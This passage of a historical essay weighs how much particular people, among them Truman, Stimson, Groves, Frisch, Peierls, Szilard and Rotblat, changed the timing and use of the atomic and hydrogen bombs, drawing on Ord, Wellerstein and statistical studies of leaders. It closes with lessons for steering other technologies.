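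Wellerstein also thinks that Nagasaki surprised Truman. The timetable Truman saw at Potsdam covered only plutonium bombs, and gave about 6 August for the first bomb "of tested type" and about 24 August for the second. Someone who did not know that the uranium bomb was a separate, untested design could easily have expected a single attack in early August.

The problem with this account is that Stimson had told Truman a good deal more on 6 June. He presented the Interim Committee's recommendations and said he was afraid that the Air Force would leave Japan "so thoroughly bombed out that the new weapon would not have a fair background". Truman laughed and said he understood. A bomb meant for a naval base would not need an undamaged city as its background, so Truman had at least heard that the target was a city.

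Truman may not have understood what he heard once in a short meeting, and by late July Stimson was emphasising how different Kyoto was. Truman could also have forgotten, or preferred to believe the more comfortable version. Wellerstein may well be right about what Truman believed at Potsdam, but Truman had been given the chance to know better.

Other historians have responded favourably to the book so far. Ross finds the argument about 1945 compelling but thinks the chapters on later years move too quickly. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Reviews* includes praise from Michael Gordin and from Richard Rhodes, who says he learned much from the book, though an author's own page is unlikely to include objections. Wellerstein says that most scholars read the diary differently from him. Get History's *Road to Surrender*, an extract from another book, agrees that the process was essentially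 unstoppable by the time Truman took office, but gives him more credit for taking responsibility.

Truman could have stopped the bombing, and his failure to do so mattered, but on the evidence from 1945, almost anyone who had become president that April and trusted the same advisers would have let it go ahead. Ord's claim that Truman was among the most influential individuals because he "decided to use the bomb on Japan" is therefore too strong. Truman's order of 10 August is a better example of personal influence, because the generals were pressing him to do the opposite.

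### Would Roosevelt have acted differently?

Roosevelt knew far more about the bomb than Truman did and, Wellerstein thinks, took more interest in the details. He would have been less likely to mistake Hiroshima for a military base. But Malloy finds that Roosevelt, too, never directly considered whether to use the bomb, and that he and Stimson put off the question of targets. In September 1944 he and Churchill agreed in a private memorandum that the bomb might perhaps be used against Japan after "mature consideration". Roosevelt was still president in March 1945, when American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid.

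He would therefore probably have used the bomb on a city. He might have been more flexible about the terms of surrender, since he had let Italy negotiate in 1943 after demanding its unconditional surrender.

### Was unconditional surrender an accident?

Ord argues that the Allies needed the bomb, or an invasion, only because they insisted on Japan's unconditional surrender, and that this demand began as a slip of the tongue. Roosevelt announced it in January 1943, after meeting Churchill at Casablanca in Morocco. He later said he had been thinking of the Civil War general Ulysses Grant, nicknamed "Unconditional Surrender", and the phrase came out. In Ord's account, Churchill then felt he had to repeat it, and both men were too proud to withdraw the demand.

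Roosevelt's story is unreliable. Earlier that month he had told his military chiefs that he intended to raise unconditional surrender with Churchill, and during the conference Churchill asked his cabinet in London what it thought of a public statement. The notes Roosevelt took to the press conference also contained the phrase. Churchill may have been surprised by the timing of the announcement, but the policy was deliberate.

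Even if the demand for unconditional surrender had been an accident in 1943, that would not explain why it was still in place in July 1945. American officials had several chances to change it. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended defining "unconditional surrender" so that the Japanese would not think it meant national destruction. On 28 May Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan who was running the State Department, asked Truman to promise that the Japanese could keep their Emperor. Truman said he had been thinking along the same lines and told Grew to consult the military.

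Stimson liked the idea, but at a meeting the next day he said the time was wrong, and Marshall agreed. Grew never learned why. Stimson wrote in his diary that it was "an awkward meeting" because he could not mention the bomb in front of some of the people there. He expected to return to the subject once the bomb was nearly ready.

When Stimson pressed for a promise about the Emperor at Potsdam, he had to persuade James Byrnes, the new Secretary of State, who opposed any such promise. Churchill also appealed to Truman, according to *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That hardly fits Ord's picture of Churchill as too proud to step back. Truman sided with Byrnes. Malloy thinks Stimson and Marshall had passed up the best opportunity in May.

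A promise might have shortened the war, but Ord goes too far in suggesting that the wording was the only obstacle. The militarists still had a slight majority on Japan's ruling council, and even after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion, the Japanese spent several days trying to clarify the Emperor's future.

### The scientists who tried to change the plan

In 1944 Niels Bohr made the most ambitious proposal, which was to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of preventing an arms race. Ord says that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, but that Churchill rejected the idea out of hand because he opposed concessions to the Soviets.

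Churchill was certainly hostile, but Roosevelt cannot have been very firmly convinced, since the memorandum they agreed that September rejected telling the world about the bomb and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities. Roosevelt might have rejected the idea even without Churchill.

Ord thinks Bohr's plan had little downside, because Soviet spies were already passing on the secrets. But Beria distrusted the spies' reports, so an official announcement from the Americans in 1944 might have led Stalin to start his crash programme a year earlier, although he would still have been short of uranium. The chance of avoiding the arms race might have been worth that risk, but nobody knows how Stalin would have responded.

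In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the German refugee and Nobel laureate James Franck, argued against using the first bomb on an inhabited city. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating it somewhere like a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the report argued, a world that had seen the demonstration could share responsibility for deciding what to do next.

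People with influence had already considered and rejected the idea of a demonstration. The Interim Committee discussed it over lunch on 31 May, when Oppenheimer and Groves said that only an attack on real buildings would work. The committee then asked its four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, to reconsider. On 16 June they reported that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* quotes the committee's recommendation of 21 June, which was to use the bomb as early as possible and without warning.

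The four advisers were well qualified to judge whether a demonstration would work technically, but not how Japan's government would react. Oppenheimer later admitted that "we didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". Wellerstein thinks a demonstration was more feasible than people assume. At least one more bomb would have been ready by the end of August and three or four more in September, while the invasion was not due until November. If Oppenheimer had said this in June, Stimson might have listened, since he was uneasy about killing civilians and respected his scientists. Oppenheimer, who supported the plan, was therefore one of the few people whose opinion could have changed it.

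Leo Szilard's petition had much less chance of influencing the decision. He and 69 others on the project signed it on 17 July, asking Truman to consider the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms. Truman never saw it. Ord blames Byrnes for blocking it, but Byrnes was with Truman at Potsdam by then, and Ord may be thinking of Szilard's earlier, unsuccessful meeting with Byrnes. Wellerstein says the petition got as far as Stimson's level. Even if someone had sent it straight to Truman, it would have arrived only about a week before the bombing order.

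Szilard had worse access to leaders than Stimson, but access did not guarantee influence. Bohr reached both Roosevelt and Churchill but did not persuade them. Stimson could see Truman whenever he needed to, yet he failed to stop the firebombing or to get a promise about the Emperor. He succeeded in removing Kyoto from the target list partly because it was a small request. The planners had other cities to choose from, and the change did not delay the bomb or alter how they meant to use it. He also acted eight weeks before the final order, and he had the authority to refuse Groves before he needed Truman's support.

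Carl Spaatz, the general who received the July order, played a much more direct part in the bombing than any of the scientists. Malloy found that Spaatz wrote in his diary on 11 August, after his aircraft had dropped two atomic bombs, that he had not favoured the bomb when he first heard about it in Washington.

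## How far such effects can be credited to individuals

Stimson's removal of Kyoto from the target list is unusually easy to credit to one person, because nobody else in the government was asking for it. Most claims that one person changed the date of the bomb are harder to settle, because thousands of people worked on it, many of them replaceable, and those credited with a particular gain were often helping one another.

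### Would someone else have done it?

Scientists and inventors often make the same discoveries and inventions independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. The sociologist Robert Merton had found more than 260 cases by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily, and he noticed that people had been independently discovering this pattern itself since at least the early nineteenth century.

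Fission looks like a good example. Soon after the war, Ernest Lawrence said that Philip Abelson, who had worked in his Berkeley laboratory, had been about to discover it. If the Germans had not published, Lawrence said in a passage Wellerstein quotes, "we would have found it within a few weeks". Lawrence was arguing against secrecy in basic science, so it suited him to make the gap sound short. But Wellerstein also thinks someone else would probably have found fission soon, since groups in Paris and Berkeley were doing similar experiments.

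A few years earlier, the wait for someone else to make the same discovery would have been much longer. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but Ord notes that she offered no proof and had little influence. Before fission was known, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction, in 1933 and 1934. After the news of fission, three more physicists had the idea within about a week.

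Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and many researchers are paying attention to the problem. The chain reaction met both conditions in January 1939, but the uranium-235 bomb met only the first, because hardly anyone was asking how much pure uranium-235 was needed for an explosion. Frisch and Peierls calculated the amount in early 1940, and two Soviet physicists did so in 1941. Without Frisch and Peierls, Britain could easily have waited a year for someone else to think of it.

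Famous examples of independent discovery don't show how common it is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project, from which Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. A study of structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, found that separate teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. The rate for American patents was about 0.02%.

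Clancy then asks what would happen to an idea if the person working on it gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes it is a steady 2 or 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%, or 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

On these figures, most abandoned ideas would stay abandoned for decades, but the figures are averages over all research, most of it minor. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important, and by 1940 many physicists knew that an atomic bomb would be important.

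War makes substitutes harder to find, because scientists on opposing sides largely stop reading one another's work. Clancy describes a study of the First World War which found that citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and that the two sides' research topics diverged further each year. In the Second World War, a physicist in Moscow who had the right idea was no use to a programme in Berlin, so the relevant substitute is someone in the same country or in a country willing to share its research.

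This research is about ideas, but much of the bomb's timing depended on administrators. The government soon replaces an administrator who leaves, so that person's effect on the timing depends on whether the replacement would decide differently. Conant would have filled Bush's post at once, but in early 1941 he wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war.

Therefore, even when an individual had substitutes, the delay that person's absence would have caused has to be estimated rather than assumed to be zero. The delay affects the overall timeline only if it exceeds the slack in that step.

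### Three people and one gain of six months

Suppose that a visitor brings news of a promising weapon, a scientist takes up the cause, and an official gets the president to approve it. The result is a bomb six months earlier than it would otherwise have been. Suppose also that all three people were necessary. (The real events of 1941 were less tidy, since Oliphant's part in them is contested.)

Without the visitor, the bomb would have come six months later, and the same is true of the scientist and the official. Each claim is correct, but adding them together credits the three people with 18 months when the total gain was six. A set of biographies can overstate the gain in this way even if each one is accurate.

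Dividing the six months requires a further rule. One possibility is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation. Imagine the three people joining the effort one at a time, and credit each with whatever their arrival adds. Then average the result over every possible order of arrival. When all three are necessary, nothing is gained until the last one arrives. There are six possible orders and each person comes last in two of them, so each person's share is:

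(2 / 6) × 6 months = 2 months

The shares of credit change if some of the people can replace one another. Suppose the official is necessary but either of two scientists could have persuaded the president.

| Case | Person | Delay if only this person is missing | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three necessary | Visitor | 6 months | 2 months |
| | Scientist | 6 months | 2 months |
| | Official | 6 months | 2 months |
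| | *Total* | *18 months* | *6 months* |
| Official necessary, either scientist enough | Official | 6 months | 4 months |
| | First scientist | none | 1 month |
| | Second scientist | none | 1 month |
| | *Total* | *6 months* | *6 months* |

In the second case, removing either scientist alone makes no difference, but removing both would cause the full six-month delay. Fuchs and Hall were partly in this position because both described the implosion bomb to the Soviets.

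A Shapley share divides credit and does not predict what would have happened if someone had been absent. In the first case, the visitor's share is two months, but the bomb would have come six months later if the visitor had stayed at home. The six-month figure is the relevant one for judging how much one person could have changed. Shapley shares are useful for adding up the contributions of several people, because they sum to the right total.

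The Shapley value is also impractical for real history, because it requires an estimate for every possible combination of people. The sixteen people on Ord's list would form 65,536 combinations (2¹⁶), and nobody could estimate more than a few of them. Estimating the effect of a group as a whole is usually easier. For example, the claim that the Americans would have lost six months to a year without the British programme doesn't require dividing those months among Frisch, Peierls, Thomson and Oliphant.

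### Who gets onto the list

Ord calls his list of influential people "rather subjective". He says it presumably favours people whose actions were easy to observe, and that it leans towards those who turned out to have large effects.

The first affects who appears. Nine of the sixteen were physicists or chemists, including Fuchs. Three were heads of government, three were administrators, and the last was the spy John Cairncross. Groves is the only one whose main job was to build the factories, which took most of the money and time. Nobody from DuPont or Kellex appears, and neither does Stimson. Frisch and Peierls are also missing, although Ord himself says their memorandum "catapulted" the British programme into action. The German and Japanese programmes have no entries, and the Soviet one appears only through two of its spies.

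Missed opportunities are even harder to observe. If a German official had asked for an estimate of the critical mass in 1940, he might have changed his country's programme. None did, so there is no individual to identify.

The bias towards large effects makes individuals look more powerful than they usually are. Imagine 100 officials who are in a position to affect some huge project. Each has a 5% chance of moving its date by a year and otherwise has no effect. The average effect of an official is then:

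0.05 × 12 months = 0.6 months

About five of the hundred officials will have moved the date by a year, and historians will write about those five. A reader who took them as typical would expect the next official to move the date by a year too, which is twenty times the average for all hundred.

The five officials in this example did change the date, so the bias is no reason to doubt what they did. It matters when someone uses famous cases to predict what a person in a similar job could achieve. Ord partly deals with this by looking separately at the atomic scientists' attempts to steer events, including failures such as Bohr's plan and Szilard's petition. He finds some notable successes but says that the scientists were "not obviously creating good effects overall", which is a less flattering picture of individual influence than his list gives.

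A better sample would select people by the position they held instead of by their results. For example, a historian could take everyone who ran a national fission programme between 1939 and 1949, including those who did nothing memorable, and estimate each one's effect.

### What the participants remember

Much of the evidence about who mattered comes from memoirs and interviews, often recorded decades later by people with reputations to protect. Groves claimed some credit for holding back a third bomb, but records from August 1945 show him trying to get it ready. Heisenberg and Speer each recalled that the other side had lacked enthusiasm. The stories that reached the public first also had an advantage, which is one reason the Smyth Report did so much for physicists' reputation.

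Some participants gave testimony that went against their own interests. George Graves, whom many accounts credit with the spare channels at Hanford, said that the story was partly mythology. Marshall praised the general who had replaced him, and Teller praised Oppenheimer after testifying against him. Such testimony is more believable, though people may also praise others late in life because they enjoy being generous.

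Letters and orders from the time can correct a memoir's account of what someone did. One of Oliphant's letters, for example, corrects the usual date for his flight to America. But no document can settle what would have happened if he had stayed at home. Chadwick's insistence that the bomb project would have failed without Groves is an expert's opinion about an outcome he never saw.

The participants are more reliable on narrower questions, such as who else was working on a problem or what their rivals were proposing. In his interview, Marshall explained why he had wanted to wait before buying land in Tennessee. His explanation is a much firmer basis for estimating how much delay there would have been without Groves than further praise for Groves's energy would be.

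### Standards for a counterfactual

Some claims about what might have happened are better than others, even though nobody can test them directly. In 1996 the political psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six standards for judging them. The table applies these standards to the claim that the first atomic bomb would have come six months later without Groves.

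| Standard | What it requires | The claim about Groves |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what follows from it | "Without Groves" is vague; "if Marshall had stayed in charge after September 1942" is clearer |
| Compatible assumptions | The change and the reasoning that follows must be able to hold together | Bush had lost patience with Marshall, so Bush would have had to behave differently too |
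| Minimal rewriting | Alter as little of the known history as possible | Giving the job to Styer, Bush's first choice, would be a smaller change |
| Fit with theory | Agree with well-established generalisations | Waiting for research results does usually delay construction |
| Fit with statistics | Agree with what is known about how often such things happen | Very few projects were similar enough to provide a rate |
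| Further predictions | The reasoning should imply something else that people can check | If good management saves that much time, it should also have done so in other programmes |

The claim is weakest on whether its assumptions are compatible. Assuming instead that Styer or another energetic general had the job avoids this problem and reduces the likely delay to one to three months.

The standards are useful for exposing weak claims. Imagining that Einstein was never born, for example, clearly fails the test of minimal rewriting. But the standards don't produce a numerical estimate, and two historians could satisfy all six and still disagree by several months about Groves's effect on the timeline.

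### Comparing the national programmes

Other countries are the obvious place to look for further evidence. Ord describes the bomb as "something of a natural experiment" because all five major powers in the war tried to build one.

In a good natural experiment, chance gives different treatments to groups that are otherwise alike, and what happens to one group does not affect the others. The wartime programmes fell well short of this. When the Soviet programme revived in 1943, it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, while the Americans were building factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford. German physicists worked under bombing, and the Japanese were short of uranium. Any of these programmes could have done worse than the American one for these reasons, or because it lacked a leader like Groves.

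The programmes also shared people and secrets, so they can't be counted as independent attempts. Germany drove out physicists who then strengthened its rivals, so the same decision affected both sides of the comparison. Britain gave its MAUD report to the Americans, and Cairncross passed a summary to Moscow. The Soviets later copied an American bomb.

Comparing programmes is more useful for single steps that several teams faced with similar information. Engineers in three countries gave up on the centrifuge, so that decision probably did not depend on one manager. By contrast, British and Soviet physicists calculated the critical mass while the Germans apparently never properly tried, which probably had more to do with the people involved than with their resources.

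### Leaders who died in office

Economists and political scientists have studied the influence of individuals without choosing famous examples. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) asked whether national leaders affect economic growth. They studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. Comparing growth before and after every change of leader would have been misleading, since voters and plotters often remove leaders when the economy is doing badly.

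Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 105 who died in office outside coups, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated. They had usable growth figures for 57 of the remaining 77.

For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed by about as much as it did at other times. In fact the variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal. They converted this into the effect of a leader with this formula, which assumes that a leader's quality tells you nothing about the successor's:

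effect = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here σ is the usual variation in a country's annual growth (6 percentage points), J is the ratio of the actual variance to the normal one (1.312), and T is the number of years on each side (five). By this estimate, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over five years, that would make the economy almost 8% larger than it would otherwise have been.

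The evidence is reasonably strong. Chance alone would produce a result like this about 6% or 2% of the time, depending on the statistical test. When Jones and Olken reran the analysis as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies. The estimate rose to 2.1 percentage points for 29 autocrats, but the deaths of 22 democratic leaders produced no detectable change. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest in those without political parties. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter when institutions are too weak to restrain them.

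The usual restraints on a democratic leader hardly applied to the bomb. Roosevelt approved the larger programme at a private meeting in October 1941 and kept policy within a group of six. For this decision, he had the kind of freedom that Jones and Olken associate with autocrats. The fact that he and Churchill led democracies therefore counts less against giving them much credit for the bomb than it at first appears to.

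Roosevelt is among the 77 leaders, although he died before the growth data begin. His death is the closest thing to the study's experiment in the history of the bomb. He died of a stroke in April 1945, three months before the first test, and the work carried on as planned under a successor who knew little about the project. By then the president evidently had little effect on when the bomb would be ready, but we can't infer from this how much he mattered in October 1941, when he met Bush. We would know far more about how much that meeting depended on him if he had died just before it.

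Evidence about economic growth under heads of government, a small and unusual group, may not apply to weapons schedules or to other decision-makers. Jones and Olken also found no unusual changes in war or civil conflict after leaders died, though they warn that wars may be too rare for their method to detect an effect.

An average effect also doesn't identify the people responsible for it. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated each leader's contribution separately and found that few of these estimates were statistically significant. Similarly, Jones and Olken's results make it more believable that some individuals changed the bomb's timeline, but they don't justify crediting Bush or Groves with any particular number of months.

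### Former rebels and the decision to seek a bomb

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) argue in *When Leaders Matter* that leaders who once took part in a rebellion are more likely to want nuclear weapons, because they value national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection, and are used to taking risks. Their main example is Mao Zedong, who had fought his way to power. In 1958 he complained to colleagues that other countries would not take China seriously until it had nuclear weapons.

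A study of 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 recorded whether each leader's country was actively trying to build nuclear weapons in each year. This was true of 41 leaders in 16 countries. In the study's model, with other conditions held equal, a former rebel has nearly a 25% chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year, compared with about 4% for other leaders.

The difference might come from the countries rather than the leaders, since a country that has just been through a civil war is more likely both to have a rebel in charge and to feel threatened. Fuhrmann and Horowitz controlled for recent civil wars, the type of government, and whether leaders had taken power by force. They also compared leaders within the same country and matched rebels with non-rebels in similar circumstances. The relationship held in these tests, but they acknowledge that rebels do not come to power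 at random, so some hidden difference could remain.

Their definition of a rebel is very broad. It covers Charles de Gaulle, who fought the German occupation in uniform, and Jawaharlal Nehru, who resisted British rule in India peacefully. By their count, 29 of the 41 leaders who pursued a bomb were former rebels, but 14 of those led either France or Yugoslavia, where successive former rebels inherited the same policy. The result still held when they counted only leaders who had started a programme, so it does not depend on those who merely continued one, which would have been a serious weakness.

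The percentages can't be converted directly into dates. A steady 25% chance of starting a programme each year would mean an average wait of four years, and a 4% chance would mean 25 years, but the percentages also include years in which a leader was continuing an existing programme. Both figures are higher than they would be for a typical year because they describe a leader who has spent no time in office without pursuing a bomb. The study doesn't measure how long any programme took to succeed.

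The study does support the idea that a leader's personal history can affect whether a bomb programme exists at all. Germany never took the step of starting one, and every later step depends on it. But many people have rebel experience, so a country might well have had another former rebel available to lead it. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015), a short summary for policymakers, calls rebel experience one key factor among several.

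### Why later programmes took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans comes closest to measuring what affects when a country gets the bomb. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012), he counted 17 countries that had made a definite decision to build one, and measured the time from that decision to the first successful test or, in rare cases, to having usable weapons.

| Start of programme | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
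|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Later countries generally took longer to build a bomb, even though the physics was far better known by 1970 and most of them had run a research reactor before they started. Most experts expected the opposite. The United States took three years and the Soviet Union four, while North Korea took 29.

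Hymans blames management, arguing that a bomb programme works well when its leaders give scientists enough resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment. Rulers with few institutions to restrain them tend to interfere, which ruins their programmes. Most of the later programmes were in countries with such rulers.

The averages rest on very few cases. The later one comes from only three successes, too few for a reliable average, and South Africa's took five years, so the later programmes were not all slow. It also leaves out the countries that gave up. Hymans warns that all lists of past bomb programmes are unreliable, because governments kept the programmes secret and scholars disagree about which to count. 1970 was also the year the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Hymans finds that neither the treaty nor alliances, military threats or money satisfactorily explains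 the pattern, but their effects would be very difficult to separate with only 17 cases.

Critics of the book accepted that management matters but questioned whether a country's institutions determine it. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union and China built bombs quickly under rulers with very few restraints. The United States was the fastest, although it scored lower than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the measure of government capacity that Hymans used.

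In the same discussion, Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam Hussein left Iraq's nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani puts much of the blame on the scientist in charge, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who kept groups from sharing information and insisted on his own version of electromagnetic enrichment. Groves also kept groups apart, and his project finished in three years, so keeping groups apart can't be enough to ruin a programme. But a bad technical choice by the person in charge could do a lot of damage in a country that can't afford to try several methods at once.

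Hymans replied that "institutions are not destiny". He gives much of the credit for China's success to General Nie Rongzhen, who managed the programme and protected its scientists from political interference. In a review of the book, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) concludes that a programme does best with high priority, a gifted manager and political leaders who do not interfere.

Nie is a promising example of an individual who changed a date, but his case also makes the theory harder to test. If a brilliant manager can rescue a programme from bad institutions, then any fast programme under a dictator can be explained by finding its brilliant manager afterwards. A fair test would require identifying the good managers before anyone knew which programmes had succeeded and, as with Groves, working out who else in China could have done Nie's job.

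Hymans also starts timing the United States programme in 1942, after Roosevelt had approved the bomb. His measure therefore omits 1939 to 1941, when Briggs was moving slowly, Bush was doubtful and Oliphant was pressing them both to hurry. Fuhrmann and Horowitz cover the decision to start a programme, but they look only at national leaders. None of these statistics includes the scientists and officials who bring proposals to leaders, so evidence about them has to come from individual cases.

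## What the cases suggest for other technological transitions

Three lessons usually drawn from the atomic bomb for other technologies are each partly true but need qualifying: influence is greatest early on, it comes from controlling a bottleneck, and speeding a technology up is easier than slowing it down.

### Acting early

The general case for acting early does not depend on the atomic bomb. *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that early work on a risk is worth more than later work, other things being equal, because extra effort brings diminishing returns and more people will join later. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that some early work also sets the direction of later work, and that a large effort is hard to redirect. But he wrote that there is also a reason to wait, because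 people foresee the distant future poorly and may work on the wrong thing.

The work of Frisch and Peierls supports the case for acting early. Their few days of calculation mattered so much because hardly anyone else was asking the question. The hydrogen bomb had a similar early period. It uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in forms of hydrogen, and can be a thousand times as powerful. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that, by Edward Teller's count, three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months. One more physicist working for a year would have roughly doubled the effort, though this would not necessarily have doubled the progress.

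Szilard's secret patent shows that someone can foresee a technology too early for officials to act on it. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Ord reasonably concludes that such dismissals by experts are weak evidence. But Szilard could not yet name an element that would sustain a chain reaction, so officials had nothing to decide. His idea became influential only after others had discovered fission.

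Some decisions also came up very late. Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list only weeks before the bombing, which was early enough because nobody had yet written the final order. Szilard's petition, signed about a week before that order, was too late. Acting early in relation to a particular decision seems more useful than acting early in the technology's development.

### Controlling a bottleneck

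Briggs influenced the American programme because he chaired its only committee, and Oliphant because he could bring British findings to Americans who had not seen them. Both could have this influence without being better physicists than Szilard, who could not persuade a French laboratory to delay publishing a paper.

But a bottleneck lasts only as long as more powerful people tolerate it. In *James Hershberg's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project), the historian says that Bush and Conant "got rid of the Briggs Committee" in 1941. More powerful people also overruled the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

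Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear weapons after the war. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the commission asked the committee whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon, since a test by any country that broke the pledge would probably be detectable.

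Supporters of the bomb had already begun to bypass the committee. Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez had lobbied Brien McMahon, the senator who led Congress's atomic energy committee. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, had sent a memorandum that reached Truman. Truman then referred the question to three officials, and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, had the deciding vote. After hearing Oppenheimer's case, Acheson asked an associate, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" Truman approved the project on 31 January 1950 in a seven-minute meeting.

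Conant probably changed what the committee said. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, thought the committee might well have favoured the bomb without Conant. But Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists on either side decisively influenced Truman and Acheson, who had their own reasons for wanting the bomb.

People who are not decision-makers can also have influence. Frisch and Peierls had it through their memorandum, although as refugees they could not join the committee that studied it. They had an easier task than Oppenheimer or Bohr, however, because they were offering a new weapon to a government at war, while Bohr and Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee were asking governments to give something up.

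### Slowing down on purpose

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in January 1944 because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls his shock that March when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, according to The New York Review of Books, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large bomb project. This news led Rotblat to ask to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

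Nobody has shown that Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos changed the date of the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he described his main job as an experiment on the gamma rays that accompany fission. Los Alamos had other physicists who could do such work, and it tested the plutonium bomb less than seven months after he left.

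Joseph Rotblat might have had more effect if he had persuaded others to leave the Manhattan Project too, but security officers made him promise to keep his reasons to himself and say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. By his own account, most of his colleagues would have stayed anyway. Some were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared harming their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

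Slowing a step down usually requires everyone who could take it to hold back, whereas speeding it up may require only one of them to go ahead. Suppose that ten laboratories could each make some discovery, and that each has a 90% chance of agreeing to wait. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten wait is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Ord discusses a related problem that Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the person with the most optimistic view of the consequences decides for everybody, even if most of the others think the action is unwise. They suggest that the people concerned take a vote. Ord points out that Fermi did this when he let Szilard and Teller outvote him on publishing, but their vote could not bind Joliot-Curie's team in Paris.

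The opponents of the hydrogen bomb hoped to stop it altogether. Teller had predicted in October 1945 that opponents could only "retard its completion by some years". He meant this as an argument for going ahead, but a delay of some years would be larger than almost anyone's effect on the date of the atomic bomb.

The committee's advice cannot have delayed the decision by more than three months, the time Truman took to overrule it. Some physicists, including Hans Bethe, also stayed away from the project at first, which may have delayed it further. Teller claimed a much longer delay, testifying in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb would have arrived about four years sooner if Oppenheimer had given it moral support in 1945.

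Bethe argued in 1952 that extra people would not have helped. The idea that made the hydrogen bomb workable came from Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. Bethe called it an inspiration that nobody could have scheduled, and said that the calculations from 1950 would have led almost any scientist except Teller to give up. Galison and Bernstein point out the irony that Bethe defended the slow pace by praising Teller's genius, while Teller supported his complaint about it by describing his own idea as a natural result of earlier work.

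Bethe's point about the inspiration is persuasive, but he also called the 1950 calculations logical steps in the programme. With a larger effort in the late 1940s, researchers could have done those calculations sooner and found that the old design was failing, which would have given Teller a reason to look for a better one. The low priority of the work in those years may have delayed the hydrogen bomb by a year or two, though this is a guess. The work had low priority partly because of moral doubts after Hiroshima, but also because of technical problems and the need to produce more atomic bombs.

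The hydrogen bomb thus progressed most slowly when few people were arguing about it. Once the Soviet test had made the bomb seem urgent, organised opposition achieved little. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Bush tried to put off the first full-scale test in the hope of an agreement with the Soviets, but found no support in Washington. Even Truman could not get the test moved past election day, because the commission's advisers thought a short postponement too wasteful.

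Briggs, by contrast, probably delayed the American decision to build an atomic bomb by several months without meaning to. The rulers whom Hymans studied did far more damage to their own programmes, also unintentionally. Slowing a programme is evidently not difficult, but doing it deliberately is harder because opponents have to argue their case, which alerts the people who want to go faster. Bad management can continue for years before anyone objects.

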